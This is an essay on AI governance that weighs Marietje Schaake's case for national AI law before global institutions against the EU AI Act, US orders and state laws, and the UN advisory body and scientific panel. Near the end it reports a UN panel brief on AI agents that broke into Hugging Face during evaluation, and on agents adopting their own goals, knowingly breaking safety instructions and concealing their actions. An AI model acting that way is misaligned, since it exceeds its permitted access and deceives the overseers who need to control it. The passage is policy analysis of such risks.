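When the Code came out, the chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter issued a joint statement, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had drafted the chapter for only 5 to 15 companies and warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the 10²⁵ threshold. They wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit, well over twice the number it had a year later. They pointed out that Britain's AI Security Institute had recruited better, despite having no regulation to enforce. This counts slightly against the view that law must come first, since the British institute grew out of the Bletchley summit and had built up expertise without a law.

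The same statement contains perhaps the best practical argument that domestic law can lead to cooperation. Developers who comply with the Act will give the AI Office information about their risk management that nobody else has. The chairs wanted the Office to use this knowledge in international forums and to work closely with other jurisdictions. A government that has inspected frontier models can contribute more to negotiations than one that has only read the companies' publications.

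### Federal orders and state laws in the United States

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers to tell the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national security, and did not give officials a general power to block releases. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring regular reports, but had not finished it when Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Congress had never passed the reporting duty into law, so Trump could end it by revoking the order.

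California was the first state to pass a law aimed at frontier developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, then signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in September 2025. Its main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of that size. New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It requires incident reports within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

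Republican leaders in Washington tried to stop states from regulating AI before Congress had written its own rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the administration still needs a court or Congress to do that.

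By mid-2026 the federal government was intervening directly in frontier AI. In *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (2026), James Görgen, an adviser in Brazil's development ministry, described a June executive order that took a frontier model off the world market. The order also created a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and scheduled a process for reviewing models before companies release them to trusted partners. Görgen observed that no legislature had voted on any of these measures. If his account is right, Washington has more control over developers than it had under Biden, but the legal basis for that control is just as fragile.

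The companies have proposals as well. Görgen reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted compulsory outside testing and a legal power to block releases, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested an industry-funded body, with voluntary submissions at first. Sam Altman was still promoting an AI version of the IAEA, but now with Washington leading it. Amodei's plan is closest to Schaake's programme, although she would probably object to a regulated company designing its own regulator.

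Stan (2026), in *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*, reported that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in September 2026 that Americans were gaining the same protections as Europeans through courts and state laws. This overstates the similarity, because California's law requires disclosure from a few companies, whereas the AI Act also lets a regulator examine a model and order changes to it.

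### Schaake's books and interviews

Schaake had made part of her argument before the essay, in August 2023, when she told the Rockefeller Foundation that "regulation" meant almost nothing until people said which rules they wanted, and asked whether governments were enforcing the policies they already had. In the GZERO Media discussion in early 2024, she extended the point beyond discrimination to competition and national security, which governments were already responsible for protecting.

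Schaake's book *The Tech Coup*, published in September 2024, is about technology companies in general and how they have taken over work that used to belong to the state. It proposes domestic measures beyond legislation. In Project Syndicate's *Marietje Schaake Says More…*, she argued that the standards in government contracts shape whole markets, and cited the US government's decision to stop using commercial spyware. She suggested a "three strikes" policy, under which software and cybersecurity companies would lose public contracts after repeated negligence or discrimination. She also argued that lawmakers should have independent technology experts to call on, as they already do for legal advice. These measures are a useful addition to the essay because a government can take them without a new AI law or international agreement.

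Schaake was less satisfied with Europe by then. She told Project Syndicate that the EU had led on legislation but needed to enforce its laws better and stop member states from pursuing different policies. She told Albergotti (2024), in *Former European Parliament member and tech critic talks AI*, that democratic governments should reassert themselves but also needed checks on their own power.

Schaake's tone on global governance also changed. In the 2023 essay, she warned governments against building global institutions too soon. Less than a year later, in the autumn 2024 GZERO Media interview *Is Silicon Valley eroding democracy?*, she complained that the EU and the United States "really do not want to see any global governance of AI". She thought they wanted to keep their freedom of action and feared having to compromise. She said a global effort was "certainly needed", partly to meet the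 needs of poorer countries. This doesn't contradict the essay, which had proposed international agreements on some subjects.

In 2026 Schaake turned more towards Europe. Her short Dutch book *De machtscode* ("The Power Code") argues that Europe and the Netherlands need a political answer to the power struggle behind AI, according to a bookseller's description, Hoeksteen Boekhandel's *De machtscode*. Brandenburg - van de Ven (2026), in *De machtscode*, announced an event in Utrecht on 30 November about how Europe could put its own interests first. With Max von Thun, Schaake also argued in Social Europe that Trump, the big technology companies and Europe's own "flawed competitiveness obsession" were endangering Europe's technological future. Her view of the American government had worsened since 2023, when she hoped that American legislation would set an example for other countries.

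### Competition can weaken domestic law

Countries compete for AI companies, so a government that legislates first may lose investment or face threats from a stronger trading partner. It may then weaken its law before other countries have copied it.

The EU's experience partly bears this out. In November 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked relief from 50 percent tariffs on European steel and aluminium to weaker EU digital laws, according to *Thrown under the omnibus*, from the think tank the European Council on Foreign Relations. World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* cited a Reuters report that the Commission had proposed the AI Act delay after pressure from large technology companies. The delay also had practical reasons, since governments had appointed few of the bodies meant to certify high-risk systems, and certification could take nine months to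 two years. It is hard to say how much each reason counted. Lutnick's demands were mainly about laws on digital markets and online content, so they bear less directly on the AI Act.

Campaigners and critics of regulation disagree about how much the EU gave up. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* called the process a vehicle for deregulation that went far beyond technical changes. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), which considered the original Act too demanding, found the changes "more cosmetic than real". The duties on frontier developers survived with their schedule intact, which suggests that outside pressure can delay a domestic law without destroying it. A second postponement of the high-risk rules would weaken that conclusion.

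The ECFR argued that concessions to this pressure would only invite more of it. The EU has not given way everywhere. In July 2026 it announced an €890 million fine against Google under its digital markets law, and Trump threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price". A global agreement could in principle remove the temptation to undercut other countries' rules, but a US government that uses tariffs against European law is unlikely to accept similar obligations in a treaty. Waiting for a treaty would therefore have left Europe with neither a treaty nor rules of its own.

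### Unequal rules and later agreement

Domestic laws might also make a later agreement harder, because each jurisdiction becomes attached to its own definitions and thresholds. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but falls below California's threshold. Each jurisdiction also has companies that have paid to comply with its rules and officials whose work depends on them. Schaake's own remark that the EU and the United States feared compromise gives this objection some support.

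These particular differences look manageable, though. Both laws lead the largest developers to write a safety framework, test for catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, and a company can use much of its work for both. The chairs of the Code hoped their chapter could be "a starting point for global standards". Governments that have tried a rule also know what it costs and whether companies can follow it, which should make negotiations better informed.

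The EU has kept pursuing international rules while applying its own. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. In October's parliamentary debate, European lawmakers broadly supported cooperation with the United States and China but disagreed about how strictly to regulate at home. Michael McNamara, who had steered the AI Omnibus through Parliament, said that "we have to start talking to people that we don't agree with". Schaake had expected domestic law to be the easier first step, but at least in that debate, lawmakers disagreed more about domestic law than about international cooperation.

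## Schaake's work on the United Nations advisory body

Schaake had served on the United Nations' High-level Advisory Body on AI for eight weeks when *Foreign Affairs* published her essay on 21 December 2023. According to the United Nations, Secretary-General António Guterres convened the body on 26 October and gave it 12 months to recommend how the world should govern AI. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Marietje Schaake Appointed by UN to High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* dates the body's first meeting to the following day. Schaake's essay warned governments against building global institutions too soon, but the interim report that she and the other members released on the day it appeared listed tasks for such an institution.

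The UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) reprints the body's terms of reference, which called for two reports. In the first, the members would analyse the options for international governance, and in the second, they could recommend the "functions, form, and timelines" of a new international AI agency. Guterres had therefore put the idea Schaake criticised on the agenda from the start, though the members were free to reject it. He also told them to respect the prerogatives of states, regions and industry, which left little room for proposals that would override national law.

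The 39 members came from 33 countries and served in their personal capacity, not as representatives of their employers. Carme Artigas, a former Spanish minister of state for AI, and James Manyika of Google chaired the body. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft and Mira Murati, then of OpenAI, were also members, so Schaake was drafting advice alongside executives of companies whose influence she wanted to limit. Schaake sat on the executive committee, and the final report lists her as co-rapporteur with Ian Bremmer, who had called for at least three new global regimes. Rapporteurs usually help write or present a group's findings. While serving on the body, Schaake was also advising Margrethe Vestager, an executive vice-president of the European Commission.

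### The interim report

The interim report sets out five guiding principles and seven functions for an international system. David Kaye, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, described the functions as running from soft to hard in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2024). At the soft end, an institution would assess the state of the science, much as the IPCC does for climate. Further along, it would make countries' rules compatible, harmonise standards, help poorer countries use AI and support research across borders. The second-hardest function was monitoring risks and responding to emergencies, and the hardest was enforcing legally binding norms. The members didn't say which of these functions should come first.

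Schaake's essay treated binding law as something an agency needs before it can do its job, while the interim report ranked binding norms as the hardest job the institution might eventually take on. The two texts don't directly conflict, because the report's scale ranks jobs by difficulty and is not a timetable. However, the advisory body's members took national laws more or less as given and asked how to fit them together, whereas Schaake objected that most of those laws did not exist.

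The advisory body's members wrote that in many jurisdictions AI governance "can amount to self-policing" by those who develop and use the systems, which is nearly Schaake's point about corporations governing themselves. They also left room for countries to regulate in different ways, and their principle on data deferred to local and regional law.

Kaye thought the members' proposals did not address the problem they had identified, the concentration of power in a few companies and states. They proposed compatible regulation, which multinational companies want anyway. A country with its own approach to data protection might be better off keeping rules that differ from its neighbour's. Kaye also found it puzzling that the interim report omitted competition law and included little about AI's harm to the environment. Both subjects are prominent in Schaake's essay, but it isn't clear whether she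 raised them in the meetings. Kaye's other main complaint was that the report did not mention the UN's own human rights office.

Others worried about the form any new institution would take. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Should the UN govern global AI*, argued that the UN has a crucial role but that a single governance body should not be the only goal. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), in its 2024 response *Governing AI for Humanity*, warned that another layer of bureaucracy would take money from UN bodies that already lacked funding and political support. APC also wanted developers to answer for the harm they cause and risky development to stop once it passed a threshold set in advance.

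### Seven recommendations

The UN AI Advisory Body published its final report on 19 September 2024. It examined seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration and a G7 ministers' statement, and found that 118 countries had joined none of them and only the G7 countries had joined all seven. Schaake had criticized such agreements for lacking legal force, and the body's members added that most countries had no part in them.

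The members also complained that compliance with existing commitments "often rests on voluntarism". The same is true of everything they recommended.

| Recommendation | What it would do | Binding duties |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Publish an annual report on AI's capabilities and risks, with shorter studies in between | None. It informs governments |
| Policy dialogue | Bring governments and others together twice a year to compare policies and discuss serious incidents | None. Governments share incidents voluntarily |
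| Standards exchange | Keep a register of definitions and technical standards, and look for gaps | None. It does not make any standard compulsory |
| Capacity development network | Train officials and researchers, and give them access to computing power and data | None |
| Global fund | Pool money, equipment and models for countries that lack them | None. No state or company has to contribute |
| Data framework | Set common principles for training data and draft model agreements for sharing it | None on states. A model contract would bind only those who sign it |
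| AI office in the UN Secretariat | Support the other six and coordinate UN agencies | None outside the UN |

The data framework comes closest to law, but the members wrote that even its results "need not be binding law". This fits Schaake's account fairly well, since the UN's products would gain legal force only when a state wrote them into its own rules, as a legislature could do with a standard from the exchange.

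Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation that had supported the advisory body's work, was among the outside readers who saw the final report as a retreat. Its *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) said the text felt more like a "plug-in" than the ambitious intervention of the interim report. The organisation regretted that the body's members now put less weight on coordinating norms and more on cooperation in general. It thought the UN should build the capacity to monitor risks and harmonise standards before it helped countries gain access to AI. It also feared that a central office in New York would be more closed to civil society than the scattered UN forums it would partly displace. The complaint about lost ambition seems right, because the interim report at least placed binding norms among the functions of a future system, while the final report mentions enforcement only as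 something states might need later.

### The question of an agency

The UN AI Advisory Body ended its final report with a discussion of institutional models, because its terms of reference included the question of an agency. The members wrote that they "do not currently recommend establishing such an agency". During their consultations, they had concluded that nobody had yet made the case for a body with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and had found little interest among governments in an expensive new organisation.

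Like Schaake, the members doubted the nuclear comparison, partly because companies rather than states hold much of the most powerful AI. The IAEA was built on a bargain that gave countries access to peaceful nuclear technology in return for guarantees against weapons. The bargain worked on weapons that were expensive to build and difficult to hide, and the members expected AI weapons to be neither. They were also cautious about comparisons with aviation and shipping. International agencies set norms for those industries, but established national regulators apply them and can easily tell a civilian aircraft from a military one. General-purpose AI has no clear line between civilian and military uses, and in 2024 few countries had a regulator for it.

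They were more positive about bodies that work without a treaty. A bad review from the Financial Action Task Force, for example, damages a country's reputation, which shows that oversight does not always need a treaty first. This oversight still depends on domestic law, because the reviewers check whether each country has suitable rules and applies them.

The members disagreed with Schaake mainly about what should prompt governments to create an agency. She wanted to wait until there was law for it to supervise. They tied the decision to the level of danger, and listed some possible thresholds:

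- developers might be about to build AI systems that nobody could control or contain;
- someone might deploy systems that investigators could not trace to any person, company or state;
- AI systems might show signs of "superintelligence".

They also warned that a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to emerge. If one of these thresholds is crossed, states could need an agency before their parliaments finish legislating. Schaake does not clearly address this problem in her essay, but she wanted a weapons agreement immediately, which suggests she would have made exceptions for serious dangers.

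At the launch, Artigas said the aim was to align the practices of national regulators, not to replace them, heise online reported in *UN enters the game as a global AI governance platform*. Two months later, she explained at a conference why she opposed an international AI agency, as Burleigh (2024) reported in *This United Nations AI official explains why she doesn't want an international agency*.

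### Whether the UN work contradicts the essay

Schaake spoke warmly of the UN while serving on its AI advisory body. In GZERO Media's *Singapore sets an example on AI governance*, she said she was looking forward to the body's first in-person meeting in New York. In a March 2024 interview with Project Syndicate, she said the UN had a "vital role to play in giving new meaning to the UN Charter", which she described as the basis of human rights, international law and global legitimacy. She wanted the body to consider the "lived experiences and interests of people in the Global South", which she thought technology policy too often ignored. She also contrasted countries that can concentrate on regulation and investment with developing countries whose governments worry more about getting access to AI at all.

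Schaake's work on the advisory body could be read as contradicting her article. She told governments that the quest for international cooperation was premature, then spent a year working on it. The body's final report calls the need for global governance "irrefutable" and proposes several new institutions, although most countries still had no AI law. It also describes the idea of any one state or group of states controlling AI as an "illusion", which is in tension with her hope that European and American legislation would lead the way.

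Schaake was a co-rapporteur, but the report records a "majority consensus" and the members did not expect anyone to endorse every point, so nobody can safely attribute a particular sentence to her.

The final report is also consistent with what Schaake had argued. She had objected to an agency that would monitor compliance before there were rules to comply with, and the report recommends no such agency. She had said that an independent research panel would be useful, and the report's first recommendation is to create one. Several other recommendations could help countries regulate. The capacity network would train public officials, and the members wanted the AI office to begin with risk thresholds and safety frameworks across jurisdictions. They left competition policy to national and regional authorities. A small country with no AI specialists in its civil service will probably write a better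 law if it can draw on shared research and training.

The second reading, that advice and shared knowledge are compatible with putting domestic law first, is therefore more convincing. Her UN work also fills a gap in the essay, which was written mostly for governments with large markets and capable regulators. The advice to legislate first is of little use to a country with neither, since a foreign developer can ignore its laws.

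In the essay, Schaake criticised people who create monitoring bodies without also pushing for rules, and complained that the planners of an "IPCC for AI" asked for too little. A reader could fairly make the same complaint about the report she helped to present. None of its seven recommendations is for states to pass binding AI laws, and its closing appeal for a "new social contract" sets no deadline for passing them.

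### The Global Digital Compact and its two institutions

Governments quickly took up two of the recommendations. On 22 September 2024, three days after the final report, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact by consensus, according to a timeline in the slides for the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity*. The Compact is a political agreement on digital policy and creates no enforceable duties. In it, governments agreed to set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, and left the details to negotiations in the General Assembly. The draft Compact already included the panel when the final report came out, which helps explain the speed.

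The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025. Its 40 experts come from all regions and serve in their personal capacity. Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. The panel can publish assessments, but it cannot make rules or order a company to hand over evidence.

The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, covering subjects from the economy and security to human rights and child safety. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the experts said governments face a dilemma because they need evidence to make good policy but may miss their chance if they wait until it is conclusive. Bengio said that science could not currently guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. The dilemma is also a problem for Schaake's sequence, because a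 global body that starts only after the laws are in place might start late.

In its first thematic brief, published on 21 September, the panel examined July's break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating. As the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) explains, the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The experts were more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. They did not predict a severe loss of control, but they did not treat that uncertainty as a sign of safety. They also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. The panel worked quickly for a UN body, and its brief gave every government an assessment that many could not have produced themselves.

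The panel's independence is already in dispute. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that the panel had close links to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The brief on the Hugging Face incident is unflattering to OpenAI and shows no obvious favouritism, but such links could influence which risks and remedies the experts choose to study. Governments are another source of pressure. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, argued that such panels need both scientific freedom and political legitimacy, and that they wither if they lose the balance between the two.

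The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the panel presented its findings there. The Dialogue is open to every UN member, which makes it much broader than the AI summits or China's new cooperation organisation. Its purpose, as quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is to discuss cooperation, share good practice and help close digital divides. Its purpose does not include negotiating rules. The advisory body had wanted two meetings a year, but the United Nations (2026) scheduled the next one for New York in May 2027.

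In 2023, Schaake doubted that an IPCC-style panel would lead to a treaty. Unlike the IPCC, which reports to governments that negotiate under a convention, the AI panel reports to governments that have agreed only to talk. Guterres told governments "do not wait" when he launched the preliminary report, in remarks published by the United Nations (2026). He also said he would soon propose ways to help countries build their capacity to deal with AI, so this part of the advisory body's plan was still unfinished almost two years after the final report.

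In the September brief, the experts found that stopping the Hugging Face incident did not guarantee that people could keep AI agents under control. That finding comes close to the first of the advisory body's 2024 thresholds, the prospect of systems that nobody can control or contain. Governments therefore have some reason, by the advisory body's test, to reconsider the agency it had declined to recommend. Under Schaake's test, they would first have to give the agency's inspectors rules to enforce, which they have not yet done outside the EU and a few other jurisdictions.
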